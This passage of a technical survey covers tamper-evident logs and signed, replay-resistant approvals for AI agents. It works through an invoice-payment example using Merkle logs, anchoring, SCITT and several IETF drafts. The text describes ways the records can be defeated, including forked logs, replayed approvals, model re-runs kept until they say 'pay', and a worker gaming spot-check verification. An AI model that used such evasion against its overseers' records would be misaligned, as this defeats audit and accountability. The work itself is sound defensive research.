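A dishonest company can keep a false log alongside the true one and show them to different people. Suppose the two logs are identical up to 14 March. After that, the one it shows the supplier records a decision to put the invoice on hold, while the one it shows its auditor records a decision to pay it. In both logs, every hash link matches, every Merkle tree is correct and every signature verifies, so nobody who examines only one log can detect the fork.

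The supplier and the auditor can compare roots to find out whether the company has shown them conflicting logs. If their roots differ for the same number of entries, the logs conflict. If the numbers of entries differ, they can ask for a consistency proof, which the company can't produce if the logs conflict. The two signed roots are then evidence against the company, because nobody else should have been able to sign them.

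This works only if the people holding the roots know about one another, and a company's suppliers usually don't. An anchor helps by placing a copy of the log's latest hash with a party the company doesn't control, so that everyone can compare against it. Without one, people have to trust the keeper of even a well-built log. For example, Zhang's system uses a Merkle tree like those in public logs to record what agents do on a person's own computer. Somebody with administrator access can stop the recorder, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Zhang excludes this attack from the system's guarantees and leaves the defence, outside anchoring combined with trusted hardware, to future work.

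An anchor also sets a latest possible date for the log's entries. If the root is published on 15 March, the entries under it existed by then. The anchor doesn't show how much earlier they existed, or in what order events happened unless the entries themselves fix the order. Bayer and colleagues explain how to set an earliest possible date too, by including something in the entry that nobody could have predicted. For example, an entry that contains a hash of a morning's newspaper can't be older than that newspaper.

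### Whom each anchor asks the verifier to trust

A timestamp authority is the simplest anchor. Under the RFC 3161 standard, the company sends it a hash and receives a signed statement containing the hash and the time. The verifier has to trust the authority's clock, its honesty and its protection of its key, since anybody with the key can sign any date. A company with a forked log could also get valid timestamps for both branches. Because the authority doesn't normally disclose what else it has stamped, a verifier shown one branch wouldn't learn from its timestamp that the other exists.

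A log with several layers of protection still depends on trusting whoever signs first. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that puts a signature, an RFC 3161 timestamp and a Merkle log around each agent run. Its verifier rejected all three kinds of tampering tested. However, the paper acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

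Publishing a log's hash in a newspaper requires less trust in any one party. Surety has run a version of Haber and Stornetta's chain since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). Surety's *Our Technology* describes publishing a weekly summary hash in *The New York Times*. To change a published hash, a forger would have to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries and private hands around the world. But Surety can still rewrite an entry until the next hash is published, which can take up to a week.

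A transparency log is a public append-only log run by a third party, where many companies can enter their records or roots. Its operator could fork it too, so some logs use witnesses. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it saw, checks a consistency proof from that root to the new one, and signs the new one. Verifiers accept only roots with enough witness signatures.

Counting shows how many witness signatures verifiers should require. Suppose there are ten witnesses and verifiers require seven signatures. Two branches of the log would need fourteen signatures, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If verifiers required only five, the operator could fork the log without any witness misbehaving, by showing one branch to five witnesses and the other branch to the remaining five.

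Haber and Stornetta had proposed something similar in 1991, in which the document's hash determines which k witnesses must sign. If a fraction ε of the possible witnesses is dishonest, a forger needs about (1/ε)^k attempts to find a document that selects only dishonest ones. Even if 90% were dishonest, a forger would need about 10^23 attempts to defeat a 500-signature requirement. The scheme can therefore tolerate a largely dishonest population, although collecting 500 signatures for each document would be impractical for most uses.

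A public blockchain spreads trust more widely. Verifiers must trust that no one will gain enough control of the network to rewrite its history, and that the network will remain available. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare anchors and conclude that only a public blockchain lets two organisations settle a dispute without agreeing beforehand on whose infrastructure to trust.

Even if the supplier knows where the company posts its roots, it also has to know which blockchain account belongs to the company, because a company with two accounts could anchor a different log from each. Bindschaedler and colleagues have the company publish its account separately, for example in a signed document. If that account posts two roots for the same batch, the first counts and the second is evidence of misconduct. The supplier therefore needs an authentic copy of the company's document before the dispute.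 This is a form of prior agreement, though it requires less than choosing a common auditor.

A transparency log or timestamp authority may be cheaper for parties who already trust one. A company with only a few suppliers could use email as the anchor. If it sends each supplier the signed root every evening, it can't later rewrite that day's entries without contradicting the root in the suppliers' inboxes.

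### Certificate Transparency and SCITT

The best-known working example is Certificate Transparency, which protects connections to websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate that links a public key to the bank. Certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a careless or compromised authority could issue a thief a certificate in the bank's name. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public Merkle-tree logs. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, and browsers such as Chrome refuse new certificates without such promises. The bank can search the logs for certificates it never requested.

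Certificate Transparency relies on incentives as well as cryptography. Browsers give certificate authorities a reason to log every certificate, and website owners have a reason to check the logs for their own domain names. A company's agent log has neither incentive by default. The payment system would have to refuse any decision without proof that it was logged, and the supplier would need a way to find entries about its invoices even though the log's contents are private.

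*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) generalises the model beyond certificates. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943. The architecture, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), was written for software supply chains. A statement there might be a list of a program's components or a security test result, but the format accepts statements of any kind.

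An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its published registration policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed inclusion proof that anyone can check without contacting the service. Like the tree above, the RFC's example has eight entries and an inclusion proof of three hashes. Auditors can replay the whole log to check that the service followed its policy, which is also recorded in the log.

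In the invoice case, the company would be the issuer and could submit a salted commitment to its decision record instead of the record itself. The supplier would receive the commitment and the receipt, and could then show that the company had registered the commitment before the dispute, even if the company later denied it.

The standard requires that a service never fork its log, but leaves how to ensure this to the choice of data structure and the service's design. It lets an issuer register the same statement with several services, which reduces dependence on any one of them. It also lets a service whose key was stolen go back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. A dishonest service could claim a theft to drop inconvenient entries, so a supplier should keep its old receipts.

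Birkholz and colleagues state that registration shows only that an issuer made a statement, which may be false. The order of entries may also differ from the order in which issuers signed them. An issuer can register some statements and withhold others, so the standard advises recipients to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This check protects a recipient who sees the statement before acting on it, but the supplier in the example usually learns of a decision only after the agent has made it.

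### What each layer catches: the Agent Flight Recorder experiment

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the layers one at a time by building five versions of a recorder, each adding something to the one before. The first wrote a plain text log. The second gave every event a fixed structure and encoding. The third added a hash chain, the fourth grouped events into Merkle trees of 100, and the fifth prepared each batch's root for anchoring on a blockchain. The anchored value is a hash of the batch's Merkle root and the previous anchored value. This links the batches in a chain, so removing a whole batch leaves a visible gap.

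To test detection, they tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events by editing an event, deleting one, reordering events, or creating a fork. They tried each attack at ten positions, including the last two.

| Version | Edits caught | Deletions caught | Reorderings caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | none | none | none | none |
| Structured log | none | none | none | none |
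| Hash chain added | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | all | none |
| Merkle trees added | all | all | all | none |
| Anchoring added | all | all | all | all |

The hash chain detected every edit and deletion except those to the last event, as expected, because no later event contained that event's hash. The Merkle tree detected those too, because its root already covered the last event before the tampering. None of the versions raised a false alarm.

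These results show that the code behaves as intended, and ten positions are enough for that. They do not estimate how often the recorder would catch a real attacker, because with sound hash functions the outcome follows from the design. The edits also did not change the later hashes. An attacker who changes an event and then recomputes everything after it has in effect created a fork, which only the anchored version detected. The column for forks is the relevant one for a dispute in which the company is a suspect.

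Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes in the full version, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes in the plain log. The full version therefore added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The paper's abstract presents the 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as overhead, but its detailed results show that they are totals. Finishing a batch meant building its tree and signing a blockchain transaction, so the slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, which is still far less than a typical call to a language model takes.

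Anchoring costs more than recording, and the price depends on how long the operator will leave events unprotected. Until the recorder anchors a batch, an intruder or the operator can rewrite it freely. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing charge for 100 transactions on a test network to project the cost of anchoring 100,000 events. They compared Ethereum's main network with a layer-2 network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on the main one.

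| Events per anchor | Exposure at one event a second | Cost on the main network | Cost on layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 1 min 40 s | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 8 min 20 s | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 16 min 40 s | $689 | $0.23 |

The dollar amounts assume particular fees and an ether price of $2,500, and both vary widely. Layer-2 networks often depend on a single operator to order transactions. That operator can delay new anchors, which lengthens the exposure, but can't undo settled ones.

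If an accounts agent logs only 50 events a day, a batch of 100 stays open for two days, long enough for someone to notice a mistaken payment and rewrite the entry. A company running such an agent would do better to anchor at fixed times. At the paper's layer-2 price, anchoring every hour for a year would cost about $20. Fixed times also make delays visible. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that an operator can postpone anchoring on purpose, and that only someone watching the schedule would notice.

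Nearly all the data were synthetic events, generated in proportions taken from public documentation, and everything ran on one computer. The only real data were 38 events from five runs of a coding agent, which the team used to check the speed measurements. The pattern was the same, and the full version added about 14 microseconds per event. The team did not run a timestamp authority or a transparency log for comparison, so the experiment shows that a blockchain anchor exposes forks, but not that it does so better than the alternatives.

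The team also planted failures in simulated incidents and searched the logs for them. A text search for policy checks in the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant, while a search of the structured log returned only the relevant one. This benefit came from the structured fields, not the cryptography. No layer could reveal an event that never reached the recorder.

### When the cryptography ages

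A dispute may arise many years after the decision, when the algorithms that protected the record may no longer be secure. Once someone can forge signatures under an old scheme, a signature on an old entry proves nothing by itself, because it could be a recent forgery. It still counts as evidence if other evidence shows that the entry and its signature both existed before the scheme was broken.

A hash function can be broken in two ways. In the milder case, an attacker can find two messages with the same hash but has to choose both. A company could then prepare a "hold" record and a "pay" record with the same hash. Only new entries would lose their protection, because forging an old one would still require matching a hash that was already fixed. In the worse case, an attacker can find another message that matches an existing hash, so old entries and anchors no longer prove what was originally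 recorded.

Some anchors still work after signature schemes have been broken. Haber and Stornetta noted that linking certificates together constrains their dates even without signatures. If a log's hash is printed in a newspaper in 2026, it can still be used to detect changes to the entries it covers after every signature scheme in use that year has failed, as long as the hash function remains secure.

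For anything else, the keeper has to renew the evidence in time, using a method described by Bayer and colleagues. Given a document D with signature σ, the keeper obtains a timestamp on the pair (D, σ) while the signature scheme is still sound. If the scheme fails later, the timestamp shows that the signature was made when only the key's owner could have made it. Timestamps can be renewed the same way. Before an old timestamp C becomes unsafe, the keeper submits the pair (D, C) to a stronger service, and the new timestamp supports the date in the old one.

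Renewing a timestamp has to cover the document as well as its old certificate. Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper had suggested renewing only the certificate, and Bayer and colleagues corrected this. The old certificate identifies the document by its old hash, so once the hash function fails, a forger can attach the renewed certificate to a different document. For the same reason, a company renewing a Merkle log has to hash all the entries again with the new function, including any contents it stores separately, because a new timestamp on the old root isn't enough. If it has erased some of those contents to comply with data protection law, it can renew the entries that remain, but their link to the erased contents will still depend on the old hash function.

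A large enough quantum computer could forge RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the two most widely used kinds. In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published three standards designed to resist quantum attacks, one of which builds signatures from hash functions. A company that must keep records for decades can have its old entries timestamped by a service that uses one of the newer signature schemes.

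The company shouldn't wait for news that the signature scheme has been broken, because whoever finds a weakness may keep it secret. A timestamp obtained after somebody has learned to forge signatures can't distinguish genuine signatures from forged ones.

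## Binding a decision to its context and preventing replay

An anchored log can show that a record existed by a certain date and that nobody has changed it since. It can't show which case the record belongs to unless the record names that case. Suppose the accounts agent signs its decisions, and what it signs is the single word "pay":

σ = Sign(sk, "pay").

If an agent signs only the word "pay", its signature is valid for every invoice the company will ever receive, because the signed statement doesn't identify an invoice. Someone could copy the signature from last month's payment and attach it to a forged invoice, and the payment system would correctly verify that the agent's key signed "pay". In a later dispute, the company could also attach the signature to whichever invoice suits its case.

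### Building the statement field by field

The remedy is to put the context inside the signed statement. To see why each field is necessary, we can add the fields one at a time and look for the attacks that remain possible after each.

The first addition to the signed message is the action with its arguments, for example "pay 4,800 euros to this account for invoice 1187". If the agent signed only the invoice number, anyone who controlled the connection between the agent and the payment system could change the amount or the account.

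The statement must also name the resource the action affects, here the company's bank account and the payment system that controls it. Developers often test an agent on a copy of the real system, using invented invoices. If both systems accept the same key and the statement doesn't identify which one it is for, an approval from a test will also work on the live system.

The principal is the acting party together with the party it acts for. The signing key doesn't always identify the principal, because a company may give several agents the same key. Suppose a company's purchasing agent may spend up to 500 euros and its accounts agent up to 10,000. If the payment system reads the agent's name from an unsigned label, an intruder who controls the purchasing agent can relabel its approvals as the accounts agent's and spend up to 10,000 euros.

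The statement should also identify the policy version. Suppose version 6 of the payment policy, unlike version 7, let the agent pay into a new account without confirmation. If the statement omits the version, the company can pass off an approval under version 6 as one that met version 7. It can also claim, once the supplier complains, that version 6 still applied. A hash of the policy's text is better than the label "version 7", because the company could edit the text behind the label.

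The signature must also cover the model and its standing instructions. Otherwise the company could blame a bad payment on a model it has since withdrawn, or present stricter instructions than the agent really had. Signing these details fixes what the harness reported at the time, but doesn't prove that the named model ran.

A hash of the history ties the approval to everything the harness had recorded before it. Suppose the supplier had sent a warning about fraud and the agent paid anyway. Without this hash, the company could later pair the genuine approval with a history with the warning removed. In a chained log, the hash of the previous entry can serve as this hash.

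Even with all these fields, somebody could submit the same approval twice and make the company pay 9,600 euros. A nonce lets the payment system recognise the second copy. An attacker could also intercept an approval and submit it a month later, when its nonce is still unused but the company may have cancelled the order. The statement therefore also needs a time, so that the payment system can refuse an approval that is too old.

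The complete statement is

m = (purpose, principal, action and arguments, resource, H(policy), H(model and instructions), H(history), nonce, time),

and the agent computes σ = Sign(sk, Encode(m)). If a field is confidential and easy to guess, a salted commitment should replace the bare hash. The purpose and the function Encode deal with two ways in which even a complete statement can go wrong.

### Canonical encoding and domain separation

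A signature covers a string of bytes, so the software must first turn the fields into bytes. Joining them with no separator causes the same ambiguity as joining a salt to an amount. Invoice 1187 for 480 euros gives 1187480, and so does invoice 118 for 7,480 euros. An agent that signs an approval for the first invoice has also signed one for the second.

Writing each field's length in front of it removes the ambiguity. The first statement becomes 4:1187,3:480 and the other becomes 3:118,4:7480. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) specifies the input to each hash this way, byte by byte. The input consists of two 32-byte hashes, an 8-byte time, a 4-byte length and the agent's name.

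The opposite problem arises when one statement has several encodings. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, these two lines mean the same thing:

```
{"invoice": 1187, "amount": 4800}
{"amount": 4800.0, "invoice": 1187}
```

The same statement can be encoded as different strings of bytes. Their hashes differ, so a verifier who rebuilds the statement from a database may reject a genuine signature. A canonical encoding prevents this by allowing only one string of bytes for each statement. RFC 8785, the usual canonical encoding for JSON, puts field names in a fixed order and writes each number in only one way. Toraman's *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* also requires numbers to be integers and text to follow one standard form of Unicode, because a letter such as é has two encodings that look identical on screen.

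Ambiguous encoding can also make two programs read the same message differently. If a JSON message has two fields called "amount", some programs use the first and others use the last. The policy check might then read 480 while the payment system reads 7,480. A verifier should reject such a message instead of repairing it.

Domain separation prevents a signature made for one purpose from being used for another. Suppose the agent logs in to a supplier's portal by signing a random-looking value that the portal sends. A dishonest portal could send the hash of a payment approval instead. If the agent approves payments by signing such hashes, logging in would authorise the payment. With domain separation, the agent starts every signed message with a label for its purpose, such as "portal login" or "payment approval, live system", and each verifier accepts only messages with the label it expects.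 Toraman's receipts use such a label so that a signature on a receipt can't pass as a signature on another kind of object.

### A formal model of context binding

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) develops these ideas into a formal model. The model starts from the observation that knowing who an agent is, or that someone delegated a task to it, is not enough to determine whether the policy permits a particular request.

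An ordinary signature shows that the agent's key approved the request. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández want the agent to show that the request also satisfies the policy, without revealing confidential facts such as the agent's spending limit. They use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The verifier is a gateway standing between the agent and the systems it wants to use. It sees the public statement

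x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t).

Here id is a commitment to the agent's secret key. The value h_q is a hash of the request, covering the tool, the operation, the resource and the arguments, while h_c is a hash of the context, such as the state of the session. The policy identifier pid is a hash of the policy and its version, n is the nonce and t is the time. The agent keeps the underlying data to itself and proves that

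1. it knows the secret behind id,
2. its request hashes to h_q,
3. its context hashes to h_c, and
4. the policy identified by pid permits this request in this context, given the agent's private attributes.

The model has no separate field for the history or the model version, so both would have to go into the context. It requires canonical encoding and separate domains for the three hashes, but its formula for pid, read literally, is ambiguous because it hashes the policy's code followed directly by its version. A policy that ends in "limit 500" at version 07 would have the same identifier as one that ends in "limit 5000" at version 7.

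The paper defines each kind of binding as a game. The attacker receives a valid proof π for a statement x, changes one field to get x′, and wins if the gateway accepts the old proof for the new statement. A secure system must satisfy

Pr[VerifyAuth(pp, x′, π) = 1] ≤ negl(λ),

where pp stands for the proof system's public parameters and negl(λ) is a probability too small to matter. There is one such game for each of id, h_q, h_c and pid. Winning the game for h_q would move an approval from invoice 1187 to another invoice, and winning the one for pid would pass off a version 6 approval as a version 7 approval. A further game covers outright forgery, in which the attacker tries to get the gateway to accept a proof of a statement that is false.

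None of these games covers replay, because someone who replays an approval leaves the statement unchanged. The gateway therefore keeps a set N of the nonces it has already accepted, and applies the rule

Accept(x, π) = VerifyAuth(pp, x, π) and Fresh(n, t, N).

The freshness test succeeds only if n is not in N and t lies between two limits, t_min and t_max. After accepting the statement, the gateway adds n to N. The paper gives this bound on an attacker's chance of a successful replay:

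Adv_replay ≤ Adv_sound + ε_gateway.

The first term is the chance that an attacker breaks the proof system's soundness. The second is the chance that the gateway fails to keep or check its set of nonces properly, which cryptography cannot reduce. If the gateway restarts with an empty set, an attacker can replay any approval whose time is still within the limits. The attacker still could not change the agent, the request or the policy, because the protections against such changes do not depend on the gateway's memory.

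Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández describe the arguments for their bounds as informal sketches, and the one for replay has a gap. Soundness means that nobody can prove a false statement, but changing the nonce in a true statement produces another true statement, because none of the four conditions involves n or t. Soundness alone therefore does not stop an attacker from converting the old proof into a proof of the new statement. The argument needs a stronger property: seeing a proof of one true statement must not help anyone prove a different one.

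### Signing the nonce and remembering it

A nonce protects against replay only if the agent signs it. Suppose the agent signs every field except the nonce, which the harness puts in the message's header. An attacker copies the message, writes a new nonce in the header and submits it. The signature still verifies and the gateway has no record of the new nonce, so the company pays again. The agent must also sign the time, or an attacker could change the date on an old approval to today's.

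One party must also record which nonces have been used. In the invoice case, the payment system should do this because it acts last. It should record nonces rather than signatures, because with ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, anyone who has one valid signature on a message can compute a second one for the same message without the key. A payment system that checked only for repeated signatures would treat the second as new.

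It is also safer for the payment system to check and store the nonce in one indivisible step before paying. If it checks the nonce, pays and only then stores it, two copies of an approval that arrive together may both pass the check, and a crash just after the payment would leave the approval usable. If it stores the nonce first, a crash may leave the supplier unpaid, and someone will have to check with the bank and obtain a new approval, but the company won't pay twice.

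If a company has two payment systems, the same approval could be used once on each. To prevent this, the systems can share a record of used nonces, or the signed statement can name the system it is intended for. The record doesn't have to grow forever, because a nonce can be deleted once its approval is too old to accept. At 100 approvals a second, with a limit of five minutes, 16-byte nonces take up about 480 kilobytes.

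Nonces are less useful to an auditor who reads the records a year later without the payment system's record of used nonces. The auditor can still catch an approval presented for the wrong case, because the signed statement names the invoice and the policy. A nonce limits each approval to one use, but the agent can still approve invoice 1187 twice with different nonces, and both approvals will pass. Preventing this requires a limit on how many decisions a key can sign for one case.

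### What the prototype implements

The prototype that Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built uses Groth16, a proof system with short proofs. Its public statement is smaller than the model's:

x = (id, h_plan, n, t),

where h_plan is a SHA-256 hash of the agent's plan. The prototype binds the approval to the agent, the plan, the nonce and the time. A fixed policy is built into the circuit, which is the set of equations that the proof shows to hold, and the statement contains no policy identifier. Changing the policy means building a new circuit. The prototype leaves out the context altogether, so it would not tie the approval of an invoice to the correspondence the agent had read. It also produces no evidence of what happens after the approval.

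In 20 runs of one configuration on an eight-core desktop computer, the software took an average of 62 milliseconds to prepare the secret data, 352 to produce the proof and 309 to verify it. Each proof was 805 bytes. All three times include starting the command-line program, so a gateway that stays running should be faster.

The circuit has 531 constraints, or elementary equations. SHA-256 normally takes more than 20,000 constraints, so the prototype presumably hashes the plan outside the circuit. If so, the proof does not show that h_plan is the hash of the plan that passed the policy check. A dishonest agent could prove that a harmless plan complies with the policy and attach the hash of a different plan. The full model prevents this by requiring the proof to cover the hash.

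Nobody has independently audited the circuit. The paper lists seven kinds of test, including a wrong secret, an altered request hash and a reused nonce, but reports no results for them. Groth16 also requires a trusted setup, in which whoever generates the starting parameters must destroy the secret values behind them, because anyone who keeps those values can forge proofs. The prototype therefore supports only the conclusion that an agent can prove compliance with a small, fixed policy in under a second.

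### Nonces, time windows, counters and challenges

A verifier has four basic ways to reject an old approval, and can combine them.

| Method | What the verifier needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce chosen by the signer | A memory of the nonces it has accepted | It accepts a replay if it loses the memory or doesn't share it |
| Time window | A clock that agrees with the signer's | It accepts any number of copies until the window closes |
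| Counter | The last number it accepted from each signer | It rejects genuine approvals that arrive out of order |
| Challenge chosen by the verifier | A live connection and unpredictable random numbers | It can't accept approvals prepared in advance, and it accepts old ones if a challenge repeats |

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández combine the nonce with the time window. The window lets the gateway delete old nonces, and the nonces stop anyone from reusing an approval while the window is open. The signer still chooses both values, so an intruder who controls the agent for an hour can sign approvals dated for each day of the following month, each with its own nonce. These approvals will work even after the company has removed the intruder, unless it also replaces the key.

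A counter takes the least memory, because the verifier stores only one number for each signer. It requires approval 42 to come after approval 41, which is awkward for an agent that handles many invoices at once. If the company restores the agent from a backup, the agent may start again from a number it has already used, and the payment system will reject genuine approvals. A counter also doesn't limit how old an approval can be, so an attacker who intercepts approval 41 and blocks all later ones can deliver it after a month and the payment system will still accept it.

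When the payment system picks the nonce and sends it as a challenge, the agent can only have signed after receiving it. This shows that the approval is recent even if the two clocks disagree. It also stops an intruder from collecting approvals for later use, because nobody knows future challenges in advance. This requires an extra exchange of messages, and the agent must be available when the payment system sends the challenge.

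A challenge is usually the best choice for a payment system that already communicates with the agent. It helps a later auditor only if the payment system keeps its own record of when it issued each challenge. Otherwise the company could invent a challenge after the complaint and have the agent sign it.

### The approved action and the executed action

The methods so far protect the approval but not the payment, which is a separate event. An agent can prove that the policy permits a payment of 4,800 euros to the confirmed account, and the harness can then tell the bank to pay a different account. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández write this as VerifyAuth(pp, x, π) = 1 does not imply q_exec = q_auth, where q_auth is the request that the gateway approved and q_exec is the one that the system carried out. The agent completes the proof before the payment, so improving the proof alone cannot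 guarantee that the two requests match.

An action may also match its approval and still be wrong by the time it is executed. Suppose the gateway checks the approval at 14:00, the supplier's fraud warning arrives at 14:05 and the company pays at 14:10. Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. The hash h_c records which context the gateway approved, but it doesn't stop the context from changing afterwards.

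The simplest remedy is for the payment system to verify the approval itself and take the amount and account from the signed statement. It ignores any other instructions from the harness, so there is no second set of arguments that could differ from the signed ones. To catch changes in the context, it can look up the supplier's bank details just before paying and compare their hash with one in the statement. This works for facts the payment system can look up, but it would not catch a warning in a mailbox it can't read.

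Many existing tools don't check such statements, so Racioppi's Mandato puts a proxy in front of them. The principal signs a mandate that lists the tools an agent may use, the permitted arguments, the period of validity and any quotas. The proxy checks every tool call against the mandate, using fixed rules rather than a language model, and forwards the call, blocks it or holds it until a person confirms it. The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent can't bypass it.

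Mandato forwards the same call it checks, which leaves little opportunity to substitute another. But a mandate permits a class of actions in advance, so the proxy would forward two identical payments if both fell within the mandate and no quota had run out. The context can also change while a call waits for a person to confirm it. Racioppi aims to keep the added delay to no more than 5% of a typical tool call's duration for 95% of automatic decisions, but has not yet published measurements.

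Other remedies produce evidence that can be checked later. The bank could sign a receipt for the payment it made, and an auditor could compare the receipt with the approval. This would reveal a substituted account but not prevent the payment. Hardware attestation could show which software handled the request when it was carried out. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández mention both approaches but leave the problem open.

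They also point out that approving a whole plan once takes less work than approving every tool call separately, but leaves more steps between the approval and the last action. The company therefore needs better evidence that the agent kept to the plan.

Delegation adds another gap. If the accounts agent passes a task to a second agent, the second can prove that its own request meets a policy without proving that the first was authorized to delegate the task. Racioppi requires each delegated mandate to be no broader than the one above it and the proxy to check every mandate in the chain. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández describe a similar rule but leave it out of their formal model.

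### What the draft record formats bind

Several authors have proposed common formats for agents' records. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines chained log entries for an agent's decisions and tool calls. Emirdag and Toraman both build on SCITT, the transparency-service architecture in RFC 9943. Emirdag's format records completed actions with outside consequences, such as payments, and Toraman's is a signed receipt for each action. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for a whole session between an agent and its users or tools.

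All four are individual Internet-Drafts, which carry no standards status. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and each version expires after at most six months. Sharif's first version, from March 2026, includes the standard notice that such documents should be cited only as "work in progress". That version gives its intended status as standards track, but the IETF's listing for the draft shows no intended status and no route to publication. The April 2026 version of Emirdag's draft was due to expire on 15 October.

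The drafts differ in how much of the context they bind:

| Field | Agent Audit Trail | SCITT agent-execution profile | SCITT agent-receipt profile | Conversation records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | optional | required | required | optional |
| Who acted | agent | agent and operator, principal optional | agent and type of principal | signer and subject, if signed |
| Arguments | hash | hash | hash, with a secret key if guessable | in full |
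| Policy | optional reference | list of references, may be empty | rule identifier | no field |
| Model | optional | required | may be blank | required |
| History | hash of previous entry | hash of previous entry | hash of previous entry | whole session |
| Nonce | optional | none, but has a sequence number | none, but has a sequence number | no field |
| Time | required | required | required | optional in the signed part |

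Sharif's March version includes a worked example, similar to the invoice case, in which an agent transfers 500 pounds. The decision entry contains the word "approve", the policy's name and version, the model and the amount, but not the payee or a hash of the payment request. A hash of the payment's parameters appears only in the next entry, which records the agent's call to the payment tool. The chain fixes the order of the two entries, but a harness could follow the approval with a payment to a different account and the chain would still verify. None of the example's entries is signed.

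The August version adds the nonce and a required field stating whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. In high-risk systems, the software must log the authorisation before any action that changes an outside system. Sharif argues that a log written afterwards can't show that a policy check took place in time to stop the action. However, the harness fills in this field itself, so a dishonest operator could enter "before" even if the entry was written after the action. The optional timestamp from an outside authority would help, because an auditor could compare it with the time on the bank's record. The draft also allows verifiers to reject a repeated nonce, but only within one session, so they must check that an approval belongs to the current session.

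Emirdag writes that sequence numbers, chained hashes and capture times together prevent replay. In Emirdag's profile, an independent transparency service admits a record only if its sequence number and previous hash are correct and the operator submits it within 300 seconds of capturing it. These checks stop the operator from registering the same record twice, but they don't stop a payment system from acting twice on the same approval, because the operator creates the record only after the action is complete.

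According to Toraman's abstract, a receipt records the policy's identity, but the receipt contains only a rule's identifier. A company could change the rule and keep the identifier. Toraman leaves the policy's hash to a companion document and forbids users from claiming that a verifier can recompute the verdict from a receipt. Toraman also states in the profile that a receipt does not show that the recorded inputs were true or complete, or that the policy was adequate.

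The conversation format binds the history most tightly because one signature can cover every message and tool call in the session, including full arguments. The signer must wait until the conversation ends or reaches a defined checkpoint, so the signature often comes too late to authorise a payment. The February version, which the IETF published as *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), has no field for a nonce, a policy version or the previous record, although users may add their own. In both versions, the signature does not cover the header containing a summary of the session's identifier and its start and end times. Someone could change those times without invalidating the signature, so a verifier should read them from the signed part of the record, if the signer included them there.

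## Signing only once: re-runs, conflicting decisions and one-shot signatures

Even if a signed decision names its invoice, policy version and time and includes a fresh nonce, it may be one of several the company produced. The company may have run the model repeatedly and kept the answer it liked. It may also have signed "hold" for the supplier and "pay" for the bank. Replay checks detect neither, because each signed decision is new. Preventing re-runs requires taking the model's randomness out of the company's control, and preventing conflicting signatures requires limiting what the company's signing key can do.

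### Running the model until it pays

Suppose the accounts agent answers "pay" with probability p each time it sees a certain invoice. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one "pay" in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1, the chance of at least one "pay" is 65% in ten runs and about 90% in 22. With p = 0.01, reaching 90% takes about 230 runs, and those runs would still cost far less than the 4,800 euros at stake.

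Re-runs also make the record nearly useless as evidence about the agent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the company used a careful agent, which pays such an invoice 10% of the time, or a careless one, which pays 90% of the time. In a single run, the careless agent is nine times as likely as the careful one to produce "pay". If the company could run the agent 22 times and keep any "pay", the careless agent is only about 1.1 times as likely to produce one.

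A company can have honest reasons to run a model more than once. For example, if it announces in advance that it will run the careful agent five times and follow the majority, the agent will make a payment it shouldn't less than 1% of the time. Re-running becomes a problem when the company sees the answers before deciding which ones count.

### Fixing the inputs before the seed

Re-runs become pointless if the company has to fix everything that determines the answer before it can compute the answer. This requires a particular order:

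1. The company registers the case with an outside party, the registrar, which refuses to register the same invoice twice.
2. The company sends a commitment C to all the inputs, including the instructions, the model version, the sampling settings and the planned number of runs. The registrar records C.
3. Only then does a random value R become available, which nobody could have predicted.
4. The harness computes seed = H(case, C, R) and runs the model with it.
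5. The company commits to the answer, or reports that the run failed.

If the seed were simply H(case, C), the company could add a space to its instructions, get a new seed and try again. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes the same attack on a system that checks randomly chosen parts of a model's computation. The worker's commitment determines which parts the verifier checks, so a cheating worker can fabricate a result, commit to it privately, see which parts the verifier would check, and start again until the check misses the fabrication. To prevent this, the paper proposes that an authenticated service record exactly one commitment per session before any challenge exists.

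*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which studies how to catch someone smuggling a model's weights out through its answers, similarly assumes that the randomness is tied to the request and that retries are limited and auditable.

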